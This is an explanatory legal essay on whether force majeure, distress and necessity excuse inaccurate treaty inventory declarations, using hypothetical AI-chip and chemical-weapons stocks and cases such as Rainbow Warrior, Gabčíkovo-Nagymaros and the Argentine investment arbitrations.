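# Force majeure, distress and necessity as excuses for inaccurate treaty declarations

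## What a treaty declaration is and when international law excuses a breach

A treaty declaration is a formal report in which a state tells the other parties to a treaty, or their inspectorate, what regulated items or materials it holds, where, and in what quantity. States declare weapons and nuclear material, and under some treaties they also declare statistics. Proposed agreements on artificial intelligence would extend declarations to AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models.

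A state can fail to make an accurate declaration without intending to cheat. A fire may burn the register, a rebel army may overrun the depot, or an intruder may wipe the database. The state then cannot report by the deadline what it promised to, and the other parties cannot easily tell whether it was unlucky or is hiding something. International law has a few general rules on when misfortune excuses a breach. Many of the cases behind them concern ships driven by storms, stray aircraft and unpaid debts, so applying the rules to an inventory takes care.

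### What goes into an inventory declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), shows how much detail a treaty can require. Under the OPCW's *Article III*, a state must declare, within thirty days of the convention entering into force for it, whether it owns or possesses chemical weapons, or has any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. It must give their "precise location, aggregate quantity and detailed inventory". The convention's Verification Annex, in the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, requires the total quantity of each chemical, the name and coordinates of every storage facility, a site diagram showing the boundary and bunkers, and an inventory for each facility that covers empty munitions and special equipment as well as chemicals. The state must declare some past activities as far back as 1 January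 1946, so its officials cannot rely on memory.

Inspectors depend on a treaty declaration because it gives them something to test. They can go to the declared coordinates, count the shells in the bunker and compare the count with the declaration. A missing shell, or one found at an unlisted site, is then a discrepancy. Without a declaration, inspectors could search a country for years and never know whether they had finished. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, writes in its guide for states on providing information that declarations "form the basis for IAEA verification activities". It adds that their quality and timeliness affect how efficiently its safeguards work.

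The declaration is based on records kept at the site. In the United States, under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.31 General requirements*, operators of facilities covered by the country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA must base their reports on the records they keep. If a state's records burn, it no longer has the basis for its declaration, even if every item survives. Conversely, a bomb may destroy the items but leave the register intact in another city, so that the register lists items that no longer exist.

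### Missing, incomplete and false declarations

Suppose a treaty requires each party to report its AI chips every 31 March. One state has 10,000 chips, 6,000 at a northern data centre and 4,000 at a southern one. On 12 February a fire destroys the southern building and the only copy of its register. Staff count the 6,000 chips in the north and dig 3,100 recognisable chips out of the debris. They find no trace of the other 900, which may have melted, or somebody may have removed them before the fire.

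If the state sends nothing by 31 March, its declaration is missing. If it reports 6,000 chips in the north, 3,100 recovered in the south and 900 unaccounted for since the fire, and adds that the register burned, it has made a declaration with a stated gap. If it copies last year's figure of 10,000 and presents it as correct and complete, the declaration is false, even if the official who signs it has not heard about the fire. The case is less obvious if the state reports only "9,100". If some of the 900 turn up in another government building, that figure was also false, even though the state counted honestly and left out only the statement of the gap.

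The three failures do different damage. If a state declares nothing, inspectors have nothing to check, but everyone can see that the declaration is missing. If the state declares a gap, inspectors know how large the uncertainty is (9 per cent of the stock) and where to start looking. A false declaration may lead them not to look at all.

Any of the three can be a breach. If a treaty requires a full inventory, leaving out the 900 chips is a breach even if the state admits the gap. A breach generally does not require bad intent either. Unless the obligation itself has a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters", according to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). An honest state whose files have burned therefore still needs an excuse.

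### The general rules and their standing

The International Law Commission is a body of lawyers that the United Nations General Assembly elects to codify international law. Its articles on state responsibility, known as the ILC Articles, are the usual statement of the rules on that subject, but they are not a treaty. In December 2025 the General Assembly again commended them to governments and postponed the question of a convention to its eighty-third session, which opens in 2028, according to the Commission's guide to its work. International courts refer to the articles even without a convention. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counts 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the articles or the commentaries on them.

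The ILC Articles list six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", situations in which conduct that breaks an obligation is not legally wrongful. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures depend on something another state has done. A state that has lost records or goods would plead one of the other three: force majeure, distress or necessity.

### Force majeure

Article 23 covers a state that could not have performed its obligation. The International Law Commission divides it into three required elements. There must be an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, it must be beyond the state's control, and it must make performance "materially impossible" in the circumstances. The impossibility must result from that force or event. A force is irresistible if the state could neither avoid it nor oppose it by its own means. An event is unforeseen only if nobody foresaw it and it was not of an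 easily foreseeable kind.

The cause of force majeure may be natural, such as an earthquake or a flood, or human, such as an insurrection that removes part of the territory from the government's control or a foreign army that devastates a region. One old arbitration is similar to the case of destroyed inventory. Greece requisitioned a lighthouse from a French company in 1915, and enemy action then destroyed it. The tribunal rejected the company's claim to have the lighthouse restored on grounds of force majeure, because Greece could not return something that no longer existed.

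Greater difficulty or expense does not establish force majeure, and the International Law Commission observes that many pleas of "impossibility" have failed for this reason. The plea also fails if the state's own neglect caused the situation, even if the harm was accidental.

The second paragraph of the article sets out two exclusions. First, a state cannot rely on force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation, alone or in combination with other factors. Burundi lost on this ground to a Libyan investment company in 1991 because the supposed impossibility came from Burundi's own decision. The state's contribution must be substantial, however. A state can still plead force majeure if it acted in good faith but might, in hindsight, have acted differently, provided its conduct did not make the event any less unforeseen. Second, a state cannot rely on force majeure if it has assumed the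 risk, whether in the treaty itself, by its conduct or by a unilateral act. It must have done so unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. In the example of the fire, much would depend on why the state had only one copy of the register. Keeping a single register in a single building might be neglect, or it might be a practice that looks foolish only in hindsight.

Even a state that clears all these hurdles may find that force majeure covers less than it hoped. The reasoning goes as follows:

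1. Force majeure excuses a state only from what it is materially impossible to do.
2. The loss of records or goods can make it impossible to give an exact quantity or place.
3. To report what is still known, and to say that the rest is unknown and why, a state needs only an official who is aware of the loss and a working channel to the other parties.
4. Few disasters deprive a state of both for long.
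5. So force majeure may cover the missing figure, but it will rarely cover silence, and it will rarely cover a false figure.

Existing practice gives the third step some support. Under the NRC's *§ 75.33 Accounting reports* (1980), operators base their reports on the data available on the reporting date and may correct them later. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* has a separate heading for "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount recorded in the books and the amount found by a count. In nuclear accounting, at least, a report can admit a discrepancy without contradicting itself.

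A state that cannot complete a required inventory still seems to owe a partial one. In its remarks on Article 27, the International Law Commission expects a state to perform in part once conditions allow it. This is hard to reconcile with an all-or-nothing reading of the duty to file a complete inventory, although the wording of a particular treaty could still support that reading. The words "aware of the loss" raise a more serious difficulty, because an official who copies figures from a database that an intruder has silently altered does not know of any gap to declare. An earlier draft of the article would also have excused a state that could not know it was in breach, as the United Nations collection shows, but the final text omits those words.

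### Distress

Article 24, on distress, applies when the pilot, captain or official whose act counts as the state's has no other reasonable way to save his or her own life or the lives of people in his or her care. Unlike a victim of force majeure, this person could choose to comply, but only by putting those lives at risk. Most of the practice involves ships and aircraft. When American military aircraft entered Yugoslav airspace without permission in 1946, the United States said they had done so only to escape extreme danger. Yugoslavia protested the flights but accepted that emergencies and bad weather were a different matter.

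The International Law Commission defines the plea of distress narrowly. Lives must be at stake, and the state's agent must have a special relationship with the people in danger. Wider emergencies fall under necessity. The plea fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, on the same test as for force majeure. It also fails if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril, as when a crippled nuclear submarine takes refuge in a port that it may contaminate.

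Distress will seldom arise during an inventory, but it can. If a depot catches fire while a team is counting drums of nerve agent, the team may flee, and distress would excuse the unfinished count but not a failure to disclose it afterwards. The article precludes wrongfulness only so far as the act is needed to escape the danger, and the International Law Commission adds that duties to notify the authorities and to give information about voyage, passengers or cargo continue. It cites a 1935 Canadian decision, *Cashin and Lewis v. The King*, for the rule that a vessel entering port in distress must still report on its voyage. This is probably the closest the commentary on these three pleas comes to a ruling on declarations, and it suggests that a state should submit its declaration and identify what is missing.

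### Necessity

A state pleads necessity under Article 25 when it could have performed its obligation but chose not to. For example, a state at war might withhold the coordinates of its chip stores because it fears the enemy will read the declaration and bomb them. It cannot plead force majeure, because nothing prevents it from reporting. It must instead show that an essential interest was in grave and imminent peril, that withholding the coordinates was the only way to protect that interest, and that doing so did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the report or of the international community as a whole.

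Each of these conditions is demanding. The state must establish the peril objectively, on the evidence reasonably available at the time; fear alone is not enough. A distant danger can be "imminent" if its arrival is certain. The plea fails under the "only way" condition if any lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one, and the International Law Commission counts cooperation through international organisations among the alternatives. This is a difficulty for the state in the example, which could perhaps have given the coordinates to the inspectorate in confidence, or declared the quantities without the locations. Withholding more than the danger strictly required would still be a breach. The other parties would also reply that knowing where the chips are is the interest for which they signed the treaty.

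The plea of necessity has respectable examples. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and began spilling oil towards the Cornish coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no state protested.

A state may not plead necessity in two situations, even if the plea's other conditions are met. The first is when the state has contributed to the situation of necessity. The International Law Commission worded this exclusion more strictly than the matching ones for force majeure and distress, although the contribution must still be substantial and not "merely incidental or peripheral". The second is when the obligation rules out the plea, expressly or by implication. The commentary gives the example of humanitarian conventions for armed conflict, some of which expressly exclude the plea, while others are plainly meant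 for abnormal times. It can at least be argued that some arms declarations also rule it out, because if their purpose is to reassure neighbours during a crisis, a plea that suspends them during a crisis defeats that purpose. Whether a tribunal would agree must depend on the treaty. The disputes over Hungary's dam and Argentina's financial crisis show how strict tribunals are in practice.

### Who has to prove it

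In a dispute between two states, the claimant must in principle establish the breach. According to the International Law Commission, if the other state then invokes one of these circumstances, it must justify the excuse, since often only that state knows the facts.

The rule is hard to satisfy when records are lost, because the fire that creates the excuse may also destroy the proof of it. The state with 900 missing chips would have to rely on evidence from outside the building: the supplier's invoices and serial numbers, the fire brigade's report, last year's declaration, and perhaps the notes of the last inspection. Without supporting evidence, the excuse fails even if it is true. The ILC Articles leave open how much proof is enough, because the International Law Commission chose not to deal with evidence.

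### What happens after the excuse

The Commission calls a successful plea "a shield rather than a sword". It protects the state against a claim for this breach but does not end the obligation. Under Article 27, the state must comply again as soon as the circumstance ends, and to the extent that it ends, so an excuse that was valid on 31 March may no longer apply by June. For a declaration, this probably means performance in stages. When the telephones work again, the state must give notice that something has happened. When staff can enter the ruins, it must report a count of what they find. If the supplier sends copies of the serial numbers for the southern site in May, the state must then provide the details it could not give in March.

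The same article leaves open whether the excused state must compensate others for material loss. Such compensation would not be reparation, because the excused state did no wrong. Its purpose would be to keep a state from shifting the cost of protecting its own interests onto an innocent one. The International Law Commission left the states concerned to agree on when compensation is due. After a failed declaration, the most likely claim would be for the cost of extra inspections, though it is uncertain whether that counts as a "material loss".

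Force majeure, distress and necessity excuse a particular failure for as long as its cause lasts, but they leave the treaty in force. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets separate conditions for ending a treaty. A party may invoke impossibility to terminate only if an object indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared (Article 61). It may invoke an unforeseen change of circumstances only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms what remains to be done (Article 62).

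### When the treaty has its own rule

Under Article 55, these general rules give way where, and to the extent that, a special rule governs the matter. The International Law Commission notes that a treaty might exclude reliance on force majeure or necessity. Negotiators can also write the excuse into the obligation. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a ship passing through foreign territorial waters to stop and anchor when force majeure or distress makes it necessary, so a captain who does so commits no breach that would need excusing.

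For inventories, the relevant special rule is a loss clause, which sets out how a state reports lost or destroyed items, proves what happened and removes them from the count. Under the International Law Commission's test, such a clause displaces the general pleas only if the two rules are actually inconsistent or there is a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. Suppose a treaty gives states sixty days to report destroyed chips, and a flood cuts off the responsible ministry for seventy days. If the clause makes the sixty-day limit final whatever the cause, the state is in breach. If it merely sets a period, force majeure may still excuse the ten-day delay, and the state must report on the seventy-first day.

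## France and the Rainbow Warrior agents: force majeure refused, distress partly accepted

The leading arbitration on force majeure and distress arose because France had promised New Zealand to keep two French officers on a Pacific island for three years, but took both home early. In 1990 a tribunal considered whether illness, pregnancy and a dying father excused France. It excused France for flying one officer out, but not for keeping him in France afterwards or for removing the other officer.

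### The agreement over the two officers

On 10 July 1985 two bombs sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship of the environmental group Greenpeace, while it was moored in Auckland. Fernando Pereira, a Dutch citizen, drowned. The United Nations' *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990) gives the tribunal's account of what followed. New Zealand police arrested two agents of the French foreign intelligence service, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur. They pleaded guilty to manslaughter and wilful damage, and a court sentenced each to ten years in prison. By then the French prime minister had confirmed that French agents sank the ship under orders.

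France wanted the two officers back immediately. New Zealand would release them only into custody and wanted a way to verify that they stayed there. The governments asked the United Nations Secretary-General to decide, and in July 1986 he ruled that France should apologise, pay 7 million US dollars and hold both officers for three years at a French military facility on the island of Hao, in French Polynesia. They could not leave "for any reason except with the mutual consent of the two Governments". To allow verification, France had to send full reports on them every three months to New Zealand and the Secretary-General, and an agreed third party could visit the island on request. Three days after the ruling, the two governments put these terms into agreements and separately agreed to send any dispute to arbitration.

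France flew Mafart to Paris in December 1987, saying he urgently needed medical care he could not get on Hao. In May 1988 it brought Prieur home. She was pregnant, and France first argued that she needed a medical examination and then that her father was dying. Neither officer returned to Hao. New Zealand asked the tribunal to declare that France had broken the agreement and to order it to send both officers back for the rest of their terms.

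### Why force majeure failed

The tribunal dismissed force majeure in a few lines. It relied on an earlier draft of the International Law Commission's article and the Commission's explanation of it, under which the state "must not have had any option". A pilot blown across a border by a storm has no option, but France deliberately sent for its two officers when it could have left them where they were. Leaving them might have been harsh, and in Mafart's case dangerous, but nothing physically prevented it.

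The tribunal agreed with New Zealand that force majeure requires "absolute and material impossibility". Circumstances that make performance "more difficult or burdensome" are not enough. A statistics office that has lost half its staff, or a ministry that must rebuild a register by hand from paper invoices, would fail this test for the same reason as France.

### Three conditions for distress

Distress suited France's case better, because it applies to people who have a choice but cannot reasonably make the lawful one. The tribunal accepted unanimously that a state could plead it even where no ship or aircraft was in trouble. As the United Nations collection of materials on state responsibility records, it required France to show three things:

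1. There were very exceptional circumstances of extreme urgency, involving medical or other elementary considerations. New Zealand must have recognised them promptly afterwards, or the evidence must clearly demonstrate them.
2. France restored the original situation on Hao as soon as the emergency was over.
3. France made an effort in good faith to obtain New Zealand's consent.

A majority of the tribunal found for France on Mafart's removal. According to the Commission's summary, the danger to him was real and might have been imminent, though perhaps not life-threatening. The physician New Zealand sent to examine him afterwards did not deny this, which was valuable evidence because New Zealand had good reason to doubt France's account. The urgency excused France for acting before New Zealand agreed.

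France lost on its failure to return him. The emergency justified taking him to a hospital, but it excused his absence from Hao only for as long as he needed hospital care. The tribunal counted the breach from 12 February 1988, by which time his health no longer justified keeping him in Paris. France's obligation to hold him on Hao had continued throughout, so it needed an excuse for each further day it kept him away.

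Prieur's removal did not meet the condition of urgency. The tribunal found that neither her life nor her child's was ever at risk, and there were excellent medical facilities nearby. Her wish to see her dying father was understandable, but it was not an emergency of the required kind. The tribunal also found that France had not tried in good faith to obtain New Zealand's consent to her departure. Because her removal was unlawful, France also had no excuse for failing to return her.

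The tribunal declined to order the officers back to the island because France's three-year obligation to keep them there had expired in July 1989, before the hearings began. It treated its public finding of breach as satisfaction for New Zealand. Similarly, if a state misses a reporting deadline on a weak excuse, a ruling against it might come too late to secure the report.

It is uncertain how far the three conditions apply outside this dispute. Article 24 of the ILC Articles, which the Commission finished eleven years later, contains only a condition similar to the first. The duty to restore compliance now follows from Article 27, which covers what happens when an excuse ends. The tribunal based the duty to seek consent on the 1986 agreement, which had made consent the only lawful way for the agents to leave the island. A treaty on inventories might contain no procedure for consent. Even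 so, the headnotes that the United Nations printed above the award are a useful guide to good faith. A party that wants to depart from its obligation should provide full information in time, should not impede the other side's efforts to verify it, and should give the other side a reasonable opportunity to decide. A state that asks for more time to count its stocks could do the same.

The tribunal had relied on a 1979 report in which the Commission thought that distress might cover serious danger to a person's physical integrity, short of death. By 2001 the Commission had also narrowed the plea, confining Article 24 to threats to life, because it did not see where else to set the lower limit and expected that less serious cases would usually have another solution. It did ask for some flexibility in judging what an official does to save lives. But if Mafart's condition was "perhaps not life-threatening",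 as the Commission put it, his removal might not qualify under the present text.

### Other states that pleaded impossibility

Arbitrators had already taken a strict view of force majeure in the *Russian Indemnity* case of 1912. The Ottoman Empire blamed its financial troubles for its delay in paying compensation it owed for Russian subjects' losses in the war of 1877–78. The arbitrators accepted that force majeure could excuse a state, but according to the United Nations collection's summary, they rejected the plea because paying the debt was not materially impossible. About six million francs were outstanding, and the arbitrators thought it an exaggeration to suggest that paying or borrowing that sum would have endangered the empire.

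The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's World Court, reasoned the same way in the *Serbian Loans* case of 1929. Serbia had borrowed from French investors before the First World War and promised to repay them in gold francs. After the war it wanted to pay in paper francs, which had lost much of their value. It argued, among other things, that French wartime currency law had made payment in gold coin impossible. The Court answered that Serbia could still pay the equivalent value in other money, and that the economic disruption of the war did not release it from the debt. On this reasoning, a state that cannot perform exactly as it promised must look for the nearest alternative that remains possible. For instance, if a fire destroys the serial numbers of a stock of chips, the state may still be able to report how many there were from the purchase contracts.

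An investment tribunal applied the modern wording in 2007, in *Sempra Energy International v. Argentine Republic*. The claim arose from changes Argentina made to its rules for private investors during its economic crisis. Argentina invoked *imprévision*, a domestic law doctrine that relieves a party to a contract when unforeseen events make performance excessively burdensome. The tribunal replied that, so far as this doctrine is expressed through force majeure, it must meet the test in Article 23. It quoted the Commission's remark that difficulties caused by a political or economic crisis are not enough.

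The most recent ruling came from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on 1 August 2025. An Afghan and an Indian asylum seeker had spent weeks in precarious conditions in Ireland, which had not given them the minimum support that EU law requires. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland ‘cannot evade’ asylum obligations*, the government admitted the breach but pleaded force majeure, because refugees from Ukraine had taken up the housing normally available to asylum seekers. The CJEU's press release, *Right to asylum* (2025), states that a member state may not plead an unforeseeable influx of applicants to evade its duty to cover their basic needs. *CJEU* (2025), a note from the Irish public-interest law group PILA, explains that the EU directive on reception conditions may allow limited exceptions when housing capacity is temporarily exhausted, but the state must still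 cover basic needs.

The Irish case was decided under EU legislation and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it does not settle the meaning of Article 23. It is still instructive because the influx may well have been beyond Ireland's control and hard to foresee, yet the plea failed, since Ireland could still do the essential part of what it owed.

Most of these rulings concern money or services, and a state can nearly always find a little more of either. The debt cases may therefore make force majeure look harder to establish than it would be for a state whose records or goods no longer exist. Tribunals have accepted the plea where the loss was physical, as when enemy action destroyed a Greek lighthouse. Claims commissions have also often held that governments were not responsible for damage rebels did to foreigners in attacks the governments could not foresee.

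Physical loss is not enough by itself, however. In 1906 a bullet from rifle practice on a French warship mortally wounded an American officer aboard the USS *Chattanooga* as it entered the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. The United States accepted that the death was an accident, but obtained reparation from France on the ground that the officers in charge of the practice had failed to take proper precautions and to stop firing when the ship came into the line of fire. After a depot fire, the other parties to a treaty could similarly ask whether the state had sprinklers, guards and backup copies.

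### Counting stocks in a dangerous store

A state could plausibly plead distress to excuse an inaccurate treaty declaration if an accurate count would have required someone to risk death. Iraq's contaminated chemical weapons bunkers posed this kind of problem.

Suppose a treaty requires a state to count the nerve agent in its five stores by 30 June. On 3 June a missile hits a store where the last count found 400 drums, and some of them split open. Force majeure is doubtful, because a team in protective suits could physically walk in. The head of the depot therefore has a choice, but one option is to send people in his care into a building that may kill them. If he postpones the count, distress under Article 24 seems to apply.

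The other parties would test the plea on several points. If a drone could fly through the hole in the roof and photograph the drums, the head of the depot had another reasonable way to protect his staff and should have used it. If the drums leaked because the state had neglected them for years, the danger may be due to its own conduct. And if nobody checks the drums, vapour may drift towards a nearby town and put more people at risk than the count would have.

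The degree of danger also matters. Distress is easy to establish if staff would probably die in the building. If the contamination would only raise their risk of cancer decades later, the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal might have accepted the plea, but it is doubtful under the Commission's narrower reading. The state would then do better to ask for an extension than to rely on distress.

Even a valid plea covers only the count in the damaged store. The state can still report its counts for the other four stores on 30 June. For the damaged store, it can give the last count of 400 and its date, describe the strike, and explain that nobody has entered since. It can attach air samples and photographs, and invite inspectors to verify from a safe distance that the building is as dangerous as the state claims. Once a team can enter safely, the state must do the count. If it waits until the next annual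 declaration because that is more convenient, it makes the same mistake France made with Mafart.

Distress does not excuse a state for entering "400" as the result of a count that nobody made. Walking into the store is dangerous, but an official at a desk elsewhere can write "not counted since the strike" as safely as he can write a number. Distress excuses only what is necessary to save life, and the invented figure saves no one. The figure may also create a new danger, since a rescue team might rely on it when deciding whether they have found every drum.

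Distress might excuse a false figure in one situation. If rebels seize the depot and force its commander at gunpoint to certify that nothing is missing, signing may be the only reasonable way to save his life. The state would have to correct the declaration once he or his government could safely tell the other parties the truth, and leaving the false figure in place after that would be a breach without an excuse.

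## Hungary's dam and Argentina's financial crisis: the test for necessity

Distress covers only threats to life. A state that breaks a treaty to protect its water supply, its economy or its military sites has to plead necessity instead, and courts rarely accept that plea. The leading rulings concern a Hungarian dam on the Danube and the collapse of Argentina's economy in 2001. The judges and arbitrators had to decide how certain a danger must be, what counts as an alternative, and when a state has caused the danger itself. Neither dispute involved a treaty declaration, but the same questions would arise if a state left the location of its weapons or AI chips out of a declaration because it feared an attack.

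### Why Hungary stopped building

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams, locks and power plants on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. The larger plant would be at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and the smaller one at Nagymaros in Hungary. Under the treaty, the two plants formed a "single and indivisible operational system of works".

Work began in 1978. By the spring of 1989, builders had almost finished the Gabčíkovo sector, including a dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, that would hold back its reservoir. They had barely started on the Nagymaros dam. Many Hungarians distrusted the project by then, mainly because it might harm the river. The government suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989, halted preparations to close the river at Dunakiliti in July, and abandoned Nagymaros in October. Czechoslovakia eventually diverted the Danube on its own territory.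 In 1993, Hungary and newly independent Slovakia agreed to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, which ruled in 1997.

Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". The designers intended the Gabčíkovo plant to run in peak mode, releasing water twice a day when demand for power was highest. Hungary argued that this would lower the groundwater across a large floodplain and clog the old riverbed with sand. It also argued that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed downstream and reduce the yield of the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

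### The conditions Hungary failed

The Court accepted that customary international law recognises necessity and that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest. But it held that a state can plead necessity only in exceptional cases. The state must meet every condition, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has.

Hungary first failed to establish the danger, partly because of its own documents. In June 1989 its deputy prime minister had told his Czechoslovak counterpart that the Hungarian Academy of Sciences considered the risk unacceptable but could not say that harm was certain. A committee of the Academy wanted at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete before anyone made a reliable forecast. The two governments had not settled the final operating rules, on which much of the danger depended. The dam was also not the only cause of the problem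 with Budapest's wells, because dredging for building materials had already deepened the riverbed before 1980. Without needing to decide which side's scientists were right, the Court found that the alleged dangers were neither sufficiently established nor imminent in 1989.

Hungary also had other means. It could have tipped gravel into the river below the dam to replace what the current carried away, or treated river water for Budapest to drink. Both countries agreed that treatment was possible. It would have cost more, but that did not matter. Upstream, Hungary could have used the Dunakiliti dam to control at least part of the flow. It could also have kept negotiating. In October 1989 Czechoslovakia offered to discuss limiting or excluding peak operation and to postpone the Nagymaros deadline by fifteen months, so that Hungary could study the ecological questions.

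Finally, the Court held that Hungary had helped cause any necessity that might have existed. Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies and was "presumably aware of the situation as then known". It asked to slow the works in 1983, agreed to speed them up in February 1989, and suspended them three months later. This is the least convincing part of the judgment, because Hungary's changes of mind did not make the wells any more vulnerable and the Court did not explain how they caused the ecological danger. The Court's better point is that a state cannot easily use a risk it knew about when it signed to escape a treaty.

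By pleading necessity, Hungary also implied that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful, and it accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if it won.

### Five rulings on one crisis

In Argentina, foreign investors had bought into gas companies under rules that set tariffs in US dollars and adjusted them in line with American producer prices. In January 2002, during the financial crisis, an Emergency Law ended both guarantees. The peso then fell steeply against the dollar, which reduced the dollar value of the companies' income. The American energy investors CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra claimed compensation under a 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina. Continental Casualty, an American insurer, brought a claim over other crisis measures.

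All five cases went to arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Argentina relied on the general plea of necessity and on Article XI of the treaty, an emergency clause. The tribunals reached these results:

| Case and date of decision | Ruling on Argentina's defence | Sum awarded | Later annulment decision |
|---|---|---|---|
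| CMS, May 2005 | Rejected | US$133.2 million | 2007: committee annulled a separate finding; the sum stood |
| LG&E, October 2006 | Accepted for 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 | Over US$50 million, for losses outside that period | None |
| Enron, May 2007 | Rejected | About US$106 million | 2010: committee annulled the ruling on necessity and the sum |
| Sempra, September 2007 | Rejected | US$128 million | 2010: committee annulled the whole award |
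| Continental Casualty, September 2008 | Accepted for most claims, under Article XI | US$2.8 million | 2011: committee left the award in place |

An annulment committee can set an award aside if, for example, the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers or gave no reasons, but it cannot correct an ordinary mistake of law. *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, records that CMS won in May 2005 and that Argentina applied for annulment that September. In 2007 the committee criticised the tribunal's reasoning on necessity but had no power to replace it, so Argentina still owed the money.

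The tribunals disagreed about the same crisis, even though they had some members in common. Two of the three LG&E arbitrators, who accepted the defence, also joined in rejecting it in other cases, Francisco Rezek earlier in CMS and Albert Jan van den Berg later in Enron. Reinisch (2006), in the subtitle of *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, asked whether the split between CMS and LG&E was "unnecessary".

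### How the tribunals read "only way"

The CMS tribunal accepted that the crisis was severe and that the government had reason to act. But economists had described other responses, such as adopting the dollar as the currency or paying subsidies directly to the people and industries worst affected. The tribunal did not say which policy would have worked best. A plea of necessity fails if the state had a lawful alternative, even a costlier one, so the tribunal concluded that Argentina's measures "were not the only steps available".

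The LG&E tribunal reached the opposite conclusion about the same measures. It conceded that there might have been several ways to draft an economic recovery plan, but held that an economy-wide plan was the only way to respond and that any such plan had to deal with utility tariffs.

Much of this disagreement comes from how broadly each tribunal described Argentina's actions. It is easy to think of alternatives to "abolishing dollar tariffs for gas companies" but hard to think of any to "adopting an emergency economic package". Article 25 does not settle which description to use. The broad one seems too generous, because a state could justify almost any breach by making it part of a package that was necessary as a whole. The narrow one can be unfair if the tribunal lists alternatives without asking whether they would have worked.

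The tribunals also disagreed about how severe the crisis was. In ICSID's text of the LG&E decision, the arbitrators describe a country near collapse. Almost a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, and a quarter of the population could not afford enough food. The central bank lost 40 per cent of its liquid reserves in the last three months of 2001, and tens of people died in riots and looting. According to extracts in the United Nations' collection, the Sempra tribunal was not persuaded that the crisis had threatened the state's existence and independence, so it did not accept that an essential interest was at stake. This is a stricter test than the International Court of Justice applied to Hungary, whose existence did not depend on the Danube.

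### Who caused the crisis

The tribunals also split on whether Argentina had contributed substantially to its own crisis, which would bar the plea. The CMS tribunal traced the crisis to events abroad and to domestic policies going back to the 1980s, and found the government's contribution substantial. The Sempra tribunal agreed, and treated this bar as an application of the principle that nobody should profit from their own fault.

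The LG&E tribunal found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. It reached that view partly because it put the burden of proof on the investors, who had not shown that Argentina caused the crisis, and partly because the government had tried to slow the crisis down. Putting the burden on the investors is difficult to reconcile with the International Law Commission's position that a state must justify its own excuse. If Argentina had carried the burden, it would have had to show that a decade of its own borrowing and exchange-rate policy was only a minor cause.

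The condition is hard to apply to an economic crisis because every government's policies affect its economy, so a strict reading would bar the plea in almost every financial crisis. The word "substantial" is supposed to prevent that, but neither side of the split offered a way to measure how much a government had contributed to a crisis.

### Can any state meet the test?

The critics mainly object that a literal "only way" test is almost impossible to satisfy. According to an article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' commentary, the Enron annulment committee raised this problem in 2010. There is always more than one way to respond to a crisis, so the committee asked whether the rule requires the state's response to be the only one. It suggested that the plea might instead fail only if the state could have protected its interest without a similar or graver breach. It asked a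 related question about fault, since a crisis has countless causes. The committee annulled the Enron tribunal's ruling because the tribunal had answered neither question and had instead adopted an expert economist's conclusions.

Defenders of the strict test reply that a loose one would let any state use necessity to escape its obligations, as the CMS tribunal warned. The text is also less severe than critics suggest, because only lawful alternatives defeat the plea. A state with several ways to save itself can still satisfy the condition if all of them break the same treaty. Some states would probably pass the test, as Britain might have done over the *Torrey Canyon*.

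The critics seem to be right about economic policy, where nobody can rerun the crisis to see whether a subsidy would have worked. The reply is stronger for treaty declarations, because a state that must report its stocks has fairly few options, and a tribunal can examine each one without economic expertise. The state can report to everyone, report to the inspectorate alone, report later, or report some facts and withhold others.

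A lawful alternative may be less effective than breaching the obligation, and Article 25 does not specify how much less effective it must be before a state can plead necessity. In the Danube case, the alternatives would have protected Budapest's water but cost more. The judgment offers less guidance for a state whose lawful alternative carries, for example, a one in five chance of losing what the state is trying to protect.

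### The emergency clause in the investment treaty

Under Article XI, the investment treaty did not prevent either country from taking measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or for protecting its "own essential security interests". The clause resembles the plea of necessity, but the annulment committee in CMS explained that if the clause covers a measure, the treaty's protections do not apply to that measure, so there is no breach to excuse. A tribunal needs to consider the plea of necessity only after it has found a breach.

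The difference affects what a state must prove. The clause mentions neither an "only way" nor the state's own contribution to the crisis. The CMS, Enron and Sempra tribunals nevertheless read the general plea's conditions into it, so Argentina lost on both defences for the same reasons. The LG&E tribunal started with the clause. It rejected the investors' argument that Argentina had to show its measures were the only ones possible, and held that a state may have several responses available. It then used Article 25 only to support a conclusion it had already reached.

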